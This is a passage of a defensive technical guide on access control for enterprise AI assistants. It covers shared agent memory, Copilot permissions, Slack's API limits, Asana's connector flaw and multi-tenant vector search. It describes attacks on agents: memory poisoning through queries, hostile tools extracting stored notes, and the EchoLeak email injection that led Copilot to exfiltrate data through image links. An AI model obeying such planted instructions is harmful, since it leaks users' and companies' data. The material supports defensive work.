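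Even when each user has a separate memory store, notes can leak through the agent's tools. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the attacker controls an outside tool that the agent calls. The user's notes are in the model's context when it writes the arguments for a tool call, so a hostile tool can get the model to include them. The researchers recovered up to 80% of the stored records when they could trigger the agent without limit, and 47% with only 20 triggers by the user. The attack's influence also persisted in memory across sessions. A separate store for Martin would keep his notes from Tom, but not from the supplier of a calendar tool that Martin had connected. A company would need to limit which tools an agent can call while notes about pay are in its context, or check outgoing arguments as the earlier section on tool calls described.

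### Planting false records

Users who share an agent's memory can also change how the agent behaves for others. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person with no direct access to the memory store could plant harmful records just by using the agent. In its health example, a later user asks for one patient's prescription, and the agent retrieves another patient's. This happens because the agent saves the attacker's session as a successful example, then follows that example when somebody makes a similar request.

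The tests covered three agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which handled health records, online shopping and general questions. On average, the attacker's records entered memory in 98.2% of attempts and had the intended effect on later requests in 76.8%. In the design the paper describes, the agent uses the user's feedback to decide whether to save a record, so an attacker can approve their own records.

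Like the extraction study, this attack assumes that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that this is common, but the ChatGPT setting they cite, "Improve the model for everyone", is a poor example. It lets OpenAI train models on people's content and doesn't put one user's notes into another's conversations. A department's shared chat assistant is a better example. *MemPoison* points out that any member of such a group, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can influence the answers that others receive.

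An attacker can also be outside the company. Where each user has a separate memory, *MemPoison* describes attackers placing text in web pages, shared documents or emails that the agent reads and summarises into its notes. OWASP's ASI06 entry covers this kind of poisoning. An ordinary prompt injection stops affecting the agent when the session ends, but one that reaches memory can affect it again every time it retrieves the note.

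### Leaks when nobody attacks

Like Tom's case, a leak from a user's own stored memory needs no attacker. CIMemories tests whether a model writing a message for a user leaves out private facts that don't belong in it. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people, with an average of 147 facts each about their finances, health, relationships and other matters. They gave each model one person's facts and a task, such as applying for a bank loan, and repeated every task five times. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

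| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. Telling the models to be careful about privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to switch between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

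The leak rate counts a private fact as leaked if it appears in any message, so the rate rises with use. A fact with a 0.2% chance of appearing in any one message has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 100 messages, and the risk from repeated attacks on a browser agent adds up in the same way. GPT-5's leak rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 and 25.1% when it did every task five times. The last figure doesn't mean that a quarter of its messages contained something private. For an assistant that writes emails every day, the rate over many messages is more relevant than the rate after one task.

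The benchmark has some weaknesses. GPT-5 labeled which facts were appropriate for each task, using three personas with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. That limits the test to clear cases, but people didn't check the labels, and GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because many CIMemories facts make sense only alongside others and much of the released data has no labels.

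Training can reduce these leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B leaked about 26% of facts on CIMemories after 48 tasks. Training it to judge what fits each context reduced this to under 5%. A filter that looks for private facts in an agent's messages will miss some leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a stored fact, such as a pregnancy, can shape a model's text without appearing in it, and that an observer can sometimes infer that the fact was in memory.

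A leak of this kind could happen when Martin asks the assistant to invite Tom to the pay meeting. The assistant correctly retrieves Martin's own note and writes in the invitation that Tom's pay will stay the same. Separating users' memories wouldn't prevent this, because the note belongs to Martin.

Shared memory can also cause wrong answers without leaking any data. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that apply one user's reasonable instruction to everyone else. In one example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves this. A later user who means the calendar year then gets the wrong figure with no warning. At the invoicing company, an analyst might define an overdue invoice as one more than 60 days late. If the finance director then asks for all overdue invoices, the list could leave out those up to 60 days late.

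The researchers ran GPT-4o on two sets of health records and a simulated Slack workspace. Another user's instruction changed the result in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on the health records and 57.4% on Slack. The researchers wrote the instructions by hand to cause errors and paired them with related tasks that the agent otherwise completed correctly, so these rates don't estimate how often colleagues interfere with one another in practice. The results show that the agent often follows a misleading note once it is in shared memory.

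None of these studies tested a model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Newer models resist hostile instructions much better, as the tests of browser agents showed, so extraction and poisoning rates are probably lower for the best current agents. This resistance helps less against contamination, because a colleague's definition of an overdue invoice contains nothing suspicious for a model to resist.

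### Keeping restricted information out of memory

The simplest protection for the salary review is never to save notes from it. The program can stop writing to memory as soon as a session opens a file from a restricted folder. The block has to cover the rest of the session, because Martin's own messages will mention the figures after he has read them. Martin loses little, since he can open the review again next time.

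This rule depends on the file, so if Martin types Tom's salary from memory, the assistant may save the figure because no restricted folder is involved. A company can address this by giving HR a separate assistant with no persistent memory. Banning memory for every file with an access list would be impractical, because most company files have one. The ban works better for a few subjects, such as pay, health, disciplinary matters and legal advice.

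For other subjects, a person can review notes before the program saves them. If Martin saw the note about Tom's pay and a choice between "only me" and "support team", he would probably choose correctly. He would be less careful by the fortieth prompt, so a company should ask only about notes that other people will be able to read. Having writers review their own notes also doesn't stop an attacker like the one in Dong and colleagues' study, so someone else should approve any record that will guide other people's sessions.

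A model can do some of this cleaning. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each record to remove personal preferences and local definitions, or save nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful content. Contamination on Slack fell from 57% to 6%. On one of the health record datasets, it fell only from 71% to 33%, because the agent also saved the code it had written, which still contained the earlier user's choices.

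That result complicates the design proposed in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (July 2026), which keeps task settings and generated code, but never conversations or the agent's reasoning. This would have kept Martin's discussion of Tom out of memory, but saved code can still pass on to the next user a hidden assumption or a figure that somebody typed in. Viewers can use the saved work, but only owners and "stewards" can change it, which at least limits who can introduce a mistake for everyone.

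### One store for each user and purpose

Keeping each employee's notes separate would have prevented the leak to Tom. The company can either store everyone's notes together and filter each search by owner, or create a separate store for each person. Separate stores (hard isolation) are safer because forgetting the filter in one search of a shared store returns everyone's notes, while a similar mistake with separate stores returns at most one person's. *AIM* (2026) enforces ownership in the search index itself, so a private note can't come up in another user's search whatever the model does.

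A separate store for each purpose would keep Tom's pay out of the invitation. Martin could have one store for pay planning and another for everyday correspondence, and the assistant would search only the second when it writes to his team. The application Martin is using should choose the store, because a vague request or a hostile email could lead the model to the wrong one.

The drawback is that employees can't benefit from one another's work. If Dana's agent spends ten minutes working out why a payment failed, Tom's agent will have to work it out again. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says that systems with several agents now either share all memory or isolate each agent completely. It describes access lists for notes as a natural but unexplored middle way, though researchers at Accenture had published a similar design the year before.

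### Checking access again when an agent reads a note

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, divide memory into a private part for each user and a shared part. Every note carries a permanent record of when the system created it, which user and agents contributed, and which resources (such as databases or tools) they used. When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it may read only these notes:

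*M*(*u*, *a*, *t*) = {*m* ∈ *M* | *A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*)}

*A*(*m*) is the set of agents that helped write note *m*, and *R*(*m*) is the set of resources they used. *A*(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents user *u* may use at time *t*, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources agent *a* may use at that time. So the user must have access to every agent that helped write the note, and the current agent must have access to every resource those agents used.

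Suppose only a pay-planning agent can open the salary review, and managers may use this agent but Tom may not. If a version of Martin's note goes into shared memory, the first condition keeps it from Tom. The system uses current permissions, so if Martin changes jobs in May and loses access to the pay-planning agent, he also loses access to its shared notes.

The rule would fail at a company with one assistant for everybody. Tom may use that assistant, and it may open the salary review when Martin asks, so both conditions hold and Tom gets the note. Under the formula, anyone who may use an agent may also see what it has read. A company whose agents rely on delegated access should add a third condition, *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*u*, *t*), where *R*(*u*, *t*) is the set of sources the user may open. Tom can't open the salary review, so the note stays hidden from him. The record must also name the file,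 because if it names only the HR folder, anyone with access to the folder's holiday calendar might pass the check.

Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o and simulated users. In one test, five users with no access restrictions asked questions about news articles. Sharing memory cut calls to the agents' sources by up to 61% compared with separate memories when half of the questions overlapped. Accuracy stayed above 90%. Sharing memory also reduced calls in a test with four business roles that had different permissions, but the researchers had no correct answers against which to check the results.

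The most relevant test changed permissions while it ran. Five users repeatedly put the same 100 science questions to five agents while the researchers first granted access and then withdrew it. Users reached only the agents and sources they had permission for at each point, which shows that the permission graph worked. However, the test didn't include an attacker, and counting calls to agents and sources can't show whether a shared note contained information it shouldn't have.

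The design can also have GPT-4o remove names and sensitive details from a note before saving it to shared memory. The paper acknowledges that the model may sometimes break the policy. Even a correct rewrite can reveal too much. If a note says that one person in a team of five won't get a rise, the other four can easily work out who it is. It is safer to rely on the access check for protection and treat the rewriting as a convenience.

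Access checks become stricter as agents combine notes. If one source is open to 40 people, another to 12, and nine people can open both, only those nine should see a note based on the two. A summary of 30 such notes may be open only to the person whose session produced it. This restriction is correct, but it means shared memory helps most with widely available information, such as product manuals, and very little with restricted files.

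### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts. The note about Martin's pay plans has no use after the rises take effect, so it could expire at the end of April, while a note that a customer prefers invoices in French could last for years. OpenAI advises companies to review any lasting effects when a task ends, and a saved note is one of them.

Deletion is harder because agents build notes from other notes. If HR deletes the salary review, Martin's note remains, and so may a later summary in which the agent concluded from that note that the support team has no money for overtime until autumn. A program can find them all only if each note records its sources, as in Collaborative Memory, and the program can trace those records from the file to everything that came from it. The program should also remove copies from the search index and stop backups from restoring them.

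*GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents that share a memory help people who may have information, refuse those who may not, and stop revealing information after a request to delete it. It uses 91 long conversations among several people, with 2,218 hidden checks. These aims conflicted across a range of memory systems and models. The program therefore has to remove the record, because telling a model to forget it isn't enough.

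Deletion can also be a legal duty. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies shouldn't keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, and people can have their data erased in many circumstances. The note in Martin's store contains Tom's personal data. If memory is organised only by who wrote each note, the company will look in Tom's store, find nothing and wrongly tell him it has no notes about him. It needs a way to search every store for notes about a person, but few employees should have such powerful access.

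Other duties require companies to keep records. Tax and employment laws often set a minimum time for keeping payroll records, and in the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, including electronic records. If Tom disputes his pay, Martin's note could be evidence, and an automatic expiry in April might destroy it. The company should therefore be able to move a note to an archive that lawyers can open but no agent can search.

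### What a memory switch should do

Companies that buy an assistant depend on the settings its supplier offers. OpenAI's guide for security leaders recommends isolated memory but doesn't explain which settings would provide it. An administrator should check what a "memory" switch controls, because it could stop the assistant from saving new notes, stop it from reading old ones, delete the old ones, or do some combination of these. If it only stops new notes, the assistant could still give Tom the note about his pay even after memory is switched off.

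The memory setting should also apply to groups rather than the whole company, because HR needs memory off, while engineers may lose a lot without it. Administrators need to delete notes on an employee's behalf, for example after a poisoned email, and to see which notes influenced an answer.

A company can test much of this with an invented fact. Martin tells the assistant that the support team's next outing is to a made-up island, and Tom asks where the team is going. Tom asks again after Martin deletes the note, and again after an administrator switches memory off. If Tom gets the correct answer at any stage, his session can access the note. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it can't, because the search may have missed the note that time, so Tom should ask in several ways.

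## Company-wide search with the employee's own access: Microsoft 365 Copilot

The document store refused to open the salary review for Tom, but he learned Dana's salary from the assistant's memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that searches a company's email, chats and files, checks whether the employee may see whatever it retrieves, as the document store did. Each search runs with the access of the employee who asked, so this design often replaces a shared account with access to everything.

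### How Copilot limits its results

Copilot retrieves company data through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the content in Microsoft's office services. According to Microsoft, Copilot shows users only data they have permission to view and relies on the same access controls as other Microsoft 365 services. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Microsoft repeated this in guidance updated in August 2026.

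Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* describes a single index for the whole organisation. The index covers text files in SharePoint, where companies keep shared documents, and matches related words as well as exact ones. A file appears in the results only if the user already has access to it. Companies can build similar tools themselves. In a design Microsoft published for developers, the index stores the permitted users and groups with each document, and every search filters on that list.

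Suppose Dana asks how the invoicing company handles refunds on annual plans. Three documents are relevant: the refund policy, which everybody can open; her own emails with a customer; and a memo restricted to the finance team. Copilot retrieves only the first two, because Dana isn't on the finance team. The model never receives the memo, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal the contents. A connector with the administrator key would have fetched all three, leaving it to the model to withhold the memo.

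The filter depends on the company's own access settings. If someone mistakenly gives all staff access to the finance memo, Copilot will retrieve it for any of them.

### Files that nobody used to find

Oversharing means that more people can open a file than its owner intended. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* gives the example of a finance analyst who had access to a spreadsheet of payroll bonuses but never looked for it. Copilot can bring it up in response to an ordinary question.

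Such mistakes build up over years. An employee creates a link that works for everyone in the company because that is quicker than naming each recipient, and nobody removes it. Administrators may not notice. Orchestry's vendor guide, *Microsoft 365 Copilot data access controls*, reports that only 13% of administrators could accurately describe how sites inherit SharePoint's default for shared links.

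Copilot makes exposure much more likely, even though the cause, as Petri argues, is permissions that were already wrong. According to Orchestry, people who search a SharePoint library find what they were looking for, while Copilot also retrieves material they didn't ask for. Many files had stayed private in practice because they were hard to find, and that weak protection ends as soon as the company turns Copilot on.

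Petri recommends first keeping Copilot out of the obviously sensitive areas, then looking for less obvious oversharing. This is the right order, because a full review takes time. If a company has 60,000 files and 2% are open to everybody, checking those 1,200 files at two minutes each takes 40 hours. That review would still miss a file shared with a group that has 80 members but should have eight.

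### EchoLeak: a stranger's email and an employee's files

Correct permissions don't stop every leak. In June 2025, the security company Aim disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an outsider obtain company data by emailing an employee who used Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, traces the data along this route:

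1. The email arrived in the employee's mailbox, as any outside email can.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant, along with internal material.
3. Text in the email led the model to put sensitive data from that material into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and a Microsoft service passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

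The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, and no step violated a permission. Copilot may read the employee's mailbox and files on the employee's behalf, it showed the answer only to that employee, and browsers routinely load images. The failure was that a stranger's text determined what Copilot did with the employee's access. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

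Four separate protections should have stopped the attack or exposed it:

| Protection | Purpose | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection detector | Keep hostile messages away from the model | It passed the email as ordinary correspondence |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It missed some forms of link |
| Browser rule on image sources | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other sites |
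| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The answer didn't mention the email |

The third failure is the most instructive because browsers enforce that rule reliably. But the list of approved sources had more than two dozen entries, and one service on it that forwards requests was enough to bypass the rule.

The attack could reach only the model's context, including the conversation so far and any messages and files Copilot had retrieved. That is much less than the employee could open. But the email stayed in the mailbox, so Copilot could have retrieved it again in later conversations about other files.

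Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

Ravia doesn't describe what Microsoft changed. If the patch only closed the gaps in the link filter and the list of image sources, a similar attack could still work by sending data out another way. He says that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim was promoting its own guardrails for this problem, but customers did depend on Microsoft for a fix for about four months. They could have limited what an attacker might find by blocking Copilot's access to sensitive sites.

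### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

Microsoft's customers can restrict Copilot beyond the limits set by the user's own permissions. They attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to an email or file, then write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label.

In early 2026, this limit failed without any attacker when Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails despite customers' policies against it. In an advisory of 3 February, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.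 Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent replies presumably included the messages they answered.

Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft said nobody saw data they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the fault concerned people's own sent mail and drafts. But customers don't write such a policy to hide emails from the people who wrote them. A company negotiating a takeover might have promised the other side that no AI system would process the documents. It might also worry that a summary would end up in a report that colleagues read, or that an attack like EchoLeak would send the contents outside the company.

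The fault was an ordinary programming error in a check outside the model. Such checks also need testing, and in more than one place, because a customer who tested the policy with a labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work.

### An indexed copy or a live search

Microsoft keeps Copilot's index in the same service as the files. Assistants from other suppliers reach those files through synced or federated connectors. A synced connector copies the text into the supplier's own index, while a federated connector searches the source live with the user's token for each question. Microsoft compares the two in a white paper that promotes Copilot over its rivals, but the basic trade-off between them doesn't depend on whose product is better.

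| | Indexed copy | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | As they were at the last sync | As they are when the user asks |
| Speed | Usually fast, because the supplier already holds the text | Depends on the source, which may limit requests |
| Coverage | Can analyse a whole archive | Only what the source's own search returns |
| Breach at the supplier | Attackers may find all the indexed text | Attackers may find users' tokens and any answers the supplier kept |

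If Martin removes Tom from a project folder at 10 a.m. and the assistant's index syncs at 2 a.m. every night, Tom can still find the folder's contents through the assistant for 16 hours. With a live search, he would lose access immediately. Microsoft recommends that suppliers who keep copies check each result against current permissions before showing it. This would also block Tom immediately, but each check adds a request to the source, and the copy remains outside the company.

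Live search can also reveal more than it should. File names and short extracts still go to the supplier. In Microsoft's tests, an employee who was not in any group permitted to use a site asked Claude Enterprise about a file there. The answer confirmed that the file existed and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. The metadata presumably came from Microsoft's own search interface, so Microsoft may be partly responsible for the disclosure.

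### Slack's ban on lasting copies

Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, has turned the preference for live search into a contractual rule. New terms for programs that use its data took effect on 29 May 2025 for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). The terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies and indexes, and the use of Slack data in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025).

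The last prohibition is narrower than it sounds. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes giving live search results to a language model to answer a user's question, but developers may not store those results or train models on them.

Slack also slowed down apps sold outside its own marketplace. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) limits them to one request a minute for reading conversations, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app could copy at most 21,600 messages a day, so copying a million would take about 46 days.

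Glean, which sells search across a company's applications, told customers that the change would restrict them to "the scope and quality of Slack's search technology". It could no longer add Slack messages to its index, where it had combined them with information from other services. SearchUnify, another search company, offered to disable its Slack integration for customers. In *Supporting private channels and direct messages documents from slack*, kenseii asked the search company Elastic about extending its connector. The reply cited the new terms and rate limits and pointed to live search as the likely alternative.

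The practical drawbacks of live search became clearer when Glean moved its customers to it in March 2026. Glean's *Slack hybrid connector best practices* warns that broad or analytical questions may be slow, return only partial answers or time out. Searches of private channels rely on keywords, so a question about "revenue" can miss a message about "profit". Each employee must also authorise the connection. Google Cloud puts the limit for its own Slack connector at roughly 10 requests a minute, so a question that needs 40 searches would take about four minutes.

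Salesforce said that it wanted to handle customers' data carefully as AI raised new concerns (Cyprus Mail, *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports*, 2025). National Law Review reports a widespread suspicion that Salesforce wanted the data for its own AI products. Both motives fit the evidence. Slack's own search supports the security explanation because it follows the same principle with other companies' services. According to Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private*, it stores none of their data in its databases, so permissions can't go stale. But Slack also grants written exceptions that let some Glean customers keep a full index, which suggests that it considers the risk acceptable in some cases.

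The restrictions on outside apps don't cover customers' own tools. National Law Review warned in August 2025 that companies with internal models trained or built on Slack archives would have to redesign them. That appears too broad, because Slack had already said that customers' internal apps faced no access restrictions. In October, Slack (2025) clarified that the rules on distribution and live search apply only to third parties. A company that builds its own index can therefore still end up with stale permissions, and has to prevent that itself.

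### Whether an agent should inherit all of its user's access

Copilot and Slack's search both start from what the user may already see, so the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions for the assistant, and an employee can ask about anything they could have researched by hand.

Michael Scott, chief information security officer at Immuta, which sells data access controls, does not think an agent deserves as much trust as its user. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he argues that agents complete tasks in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. He wants an agent's access to be limited to its task and to end when the task does.

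Oversharing and EchoLeak both support his argument. The finance analyst's access to the bonus spreadsheet did little harm while a person had to look for the file. An employee who received a strange email asking for the company's most sensitive file would probably ignore it, but Copilot's model could follow the email's instructions without the employee noticing.

But someone has to decide what each task needs. Scott acknowledges that, as a security chief, he may not know whether a dataset is appropriate for a job and that its owners have to help. A company with thousands of folders can't ask their owners about every question an employee types. The user's access is therefore a sensible upper limit for an agent, with narrower limits where a leak would do serious harm.

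Slack already limits search results according to who will read the answer. If an employee uses an app's live search in a public channel, it returns only public results, even if that employee can open private channels. In a private channel, it can search that channel and public ones, but not the employee's other private conversations. Filters that check only the permissions of the person asking could expose private content to others in the channel.

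### What narrows the access

Administrators can exclude sites from Copilot without changing who may open them. The Restricted SharePoint Search setting limits Copilot to a list of up to 100 approved sites, according to *Control 1.4*, a guide by judeper on GitHub. Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen sites from company-wide search and Copilot.

These settings reduce accidental discovery more than they block access. In Microsoft's tests, Copilot could still find a file on a hidden site if the user had recently worked with that file. Microsoft also says Copilot can use any file open in an Office app, even one on a USB stick.

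Sensitivity labels give tighter control when they encrypt the file. Microsoft requires the user to have a right to extract the content, as well as to view it, before Copilot will return data from an encrypted file. A company can therefore let an employee read a contract on screen while keeping it out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft compared how four products handled such files on 18 May 2026:

| File | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
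|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Encrypted, and the user has access | Read it | Couldn't decrypt it | Couldn't decrypt it | Couldn't decrypt it |
| Encrypted, extraction forbidden, open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |

Microsoft chose the tests and sells one of the products. The first row is unsurprising because the policy was written to block Copilot. The results still matter to a company that has configured Copilot carefully and assumes that its labels restrict every assistant. Such a company also has to control which connectors and Office add-ins from other suppliers its employees may install.

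Limiting an assistant's search to the current task can reduce what it retrieves. When Dana asks for help with a customer's email, the application could search only that customer's folder and the refund policy. Restricting the assistant to what the customer can access would be stricter, but it would exclude internal notes that Dana needs for her reply. Narrow task limits don't suit broad questions that need company-wide search, such as what the company has promised its ten largest customers this year.

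Blocking outbound links would probably have been the most effective defense against EchoLeak, because it doesn't require anyone to predict questions or sort files. The assistant could show links only to documents it retrieved, and it could refuse to load images from any address the model composed, as Chrome's agent does. The browser's list of approved image sources should also exclude any service that forwards requests elsewhere. Employees would lose some useful links, but that seems a minor loss. An assistant that can also send email or post messages would still need limits on those tools.

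## Connectors and indexes that hold several customers' data

Each Copilot index holds a single company's data, so a wrong permission exposes a file to colleagues. Many software suppliers run one connector or search index for all their customers, and a similar mistake there can expose a file to another company.

### The flaw in Asana's connector

Asana, a project management software company, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers' AI agents could work with their projects and tasks. On 4 June it found a flaw that could have exposed one organisation's data to the server's users at another. Nobody had attacked Asana, and there was no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. The flaw affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The number was probably this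 low because customers had to opt in to the server, as SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) notes.

Asana attributed the problem to a "bug in our code" in its notice to customers, which the security company UpGuard (2025) quotes. Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report, though the company promised a fuller one. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the code failed to check which customer was making a request, confused two users' connections or sent one customer a response saved for another. The difference matters to a company choosing a supplier, because a separate database for each customer would help against a missing check but not necessarily against a confused connection.

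The server was offline from 5 to 17 June. Asana's status page, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described this as maintenance until 16 June, when Asana wrote to the affected customers. Anyone who had received another company's data had no reason to look for it until then, 12 days after the discovery.

Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. They could request logs of their own users' activity to judge whether their data had been exposed. Asana also reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand. The deletion depended on customers recognising other companies' data. An employee might never notice another company's task if an agent had already worked it into a summary or saved it in its memory.

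Asana has since replaced the server, and tokens for the new version work only there, according to Asana's developer guide. That restriction wouldn't prevent a repeat of the 2025 flaw, in which people with valid access could have received another company's data.

### How a search index finds documents

Suppose the invoicing company lets its support agent search the contracts and letters that customers have uploaded. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. The program converts Dana's question in the same way and searches the index for the nearest vectors, often the nearest ten. Comparing the question with every vector would be slow in a large collection, so most indexes search approximately. In a common type called HNSW, each vector has links to some of its neighbours, and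 the search follows these links towards the question while keeping a list of the best candidates. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives 50 to 200 candidates as the usual list size for ten results. The search may miss some of the nearest vectors, and the share it finds is called recall.

A close match in a shared index can belong to any customer, as it can in an agent's memory, so the developer has to store a customer label with each vector and filter searches by it.

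### Filtering before or after the search

*VADER* (2026) defines the two basic orders for filtering and searching. Pre-filtering removes the vectors that don't match the condition, then compares the question with all the rest. Post-filtering searches all the vectors, then removes the results that don't match.

Suppose a customer owns 1% of the documents in a shared index, mixed randomly with the others. The ten nearest matches to the customer's question will include 0.1 of its own documents on average, and about 90% of the time they will include none (0.99^10). A system that filters by customer after the search (post-filtering) therefore has to retrieve many more matches to return ten results.

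Das, Devadkar and Godbole (2026), in *Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates*, derive how much deeper. If the search returns *L* candidates and the customer owns a share *s* of the documents near the question, the number of its own documents among them, *X*, follows a binomial distribution. The expected recall for *k* results is then

recall = (1/*k*) × [Pr(*X* ≥ 1) + Pr(*X* ≥ 2) + … + Pr(*X* ≥ *k*)]

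For ten results and a share of 1%, this gives:

| Candidates searched | Customer's own documents among them, on average | Share of its ten best matches found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 87% |
| 1,250 | 12.5 | 95% |

A thousand candidates contain ten of the customer's documents on average, but some searches find seven and others thirteen, and the extra documents in one search don't make up for those missing from another. Das and colleagues' formula matched their measurements to within 0.2 percentage points on average when the matching documents were evenly spread.

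Real customers' documents tend to cluster by subject. A dental supplier owns many of the passages near a question about drills and few near one about parking fines. The formula overestimated recall by up to 26 points when the researchers applied a customer's average share to clustered data. They therefore advise basing the depth on the questions where the customer's documents are scarcest.

Filtering first should work better for the invoicing company. If each of the 4,000 customers has uploaded 500 documents, each owns 0.025% of the collection, and a post-filtered search would need about 50,000 candidates to reach 95% recall. Filtering first leaves 500 vectors, which the program can compare one by one without missing any. Han and colleagues also found that a plain scan beats an HNSW index on small groups. *Curator* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a third method, which several major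 vector databases used in 2024. It checks each vector's label during the search and stops when it has enough matches. This avoids guessing how many candidates to retrieve, but the search still spends much of its time on other customers' vectors.

Where the filter runs matters more for security than when it runs. As with the shared service account, a filter in the application protects data less well than one in the database. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a bug in the application's filter leaked data between tenants in 2 of 1,000 queries in a set-up that combined a vector database, PostgreSQL and a cache. No query leaked data in a set-up that kept everything in PostgreSQL and filtered there.

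Two leaks from one bug are too few to estimate how often such bugs occur, but they show how easily tests can miss one. At the observed rate, a tester who ran 100 queries would have had about an 82% chance of seeing no leak, while a service with 10,000 searches a day would leak about 20 times daily. A connector that logs in with an account exempt from the database's filtering rules would bypass them, as in the Supabase demonstration, so the paper goes too far in calling leakage "not possible" when the database does the filtering.

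### Three ways to store customers' documents

A company can put all customers' data in one index with a filter, give each customer a partition (a separately searchable part of one database), or give each customer a database with its own credential. The table shows what happens under each layout when there is a mistake or a customer leaves.

| | One index with a filter | A partition per customer | A database and credential per customer |
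|---|---|---|---|
| The program forgets to name the customer | Returns the nearest passages, whoever owns them | Fails, if the database insists on a partition | Fails, because there is nothing to connect to |
| The program names the wrong customer | Returns that customer's passages | Returns that customer's passages | Fails, if the program holds only the right customer's credential |
| Main cost | Deep searches for small customers | Some overhead for each partition | Thousands of databases to upgrade, monitor and back up |
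| Deleting a customer | Find and remove every labelled vector | Delete the partition | Delete the database and its key |

If the invoicing company forgets the filter in a shared index, the results will come almost entirely from other customers, since the customer asking owns only one document in 4,000. The program still receives ten relevant passages, so nothing appears wrong. If the index is partitioned, omitting the partition name causes an error that somebody will investigate, unless the database responds by searching every partition. Developers should test how the database behaves before they rely on this.

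Partitions don't protect data when the program names the wrong customer, which can happen if the model chooses the name. The next section covers designs in which the model doesn't choose it. Separate databases help only if their credentials are separate too. If one connector holds an administrator key to all 4,000 databases, a wrong name still opens another customer's data, so separate databases provide little more protection than partitions and cost much more.

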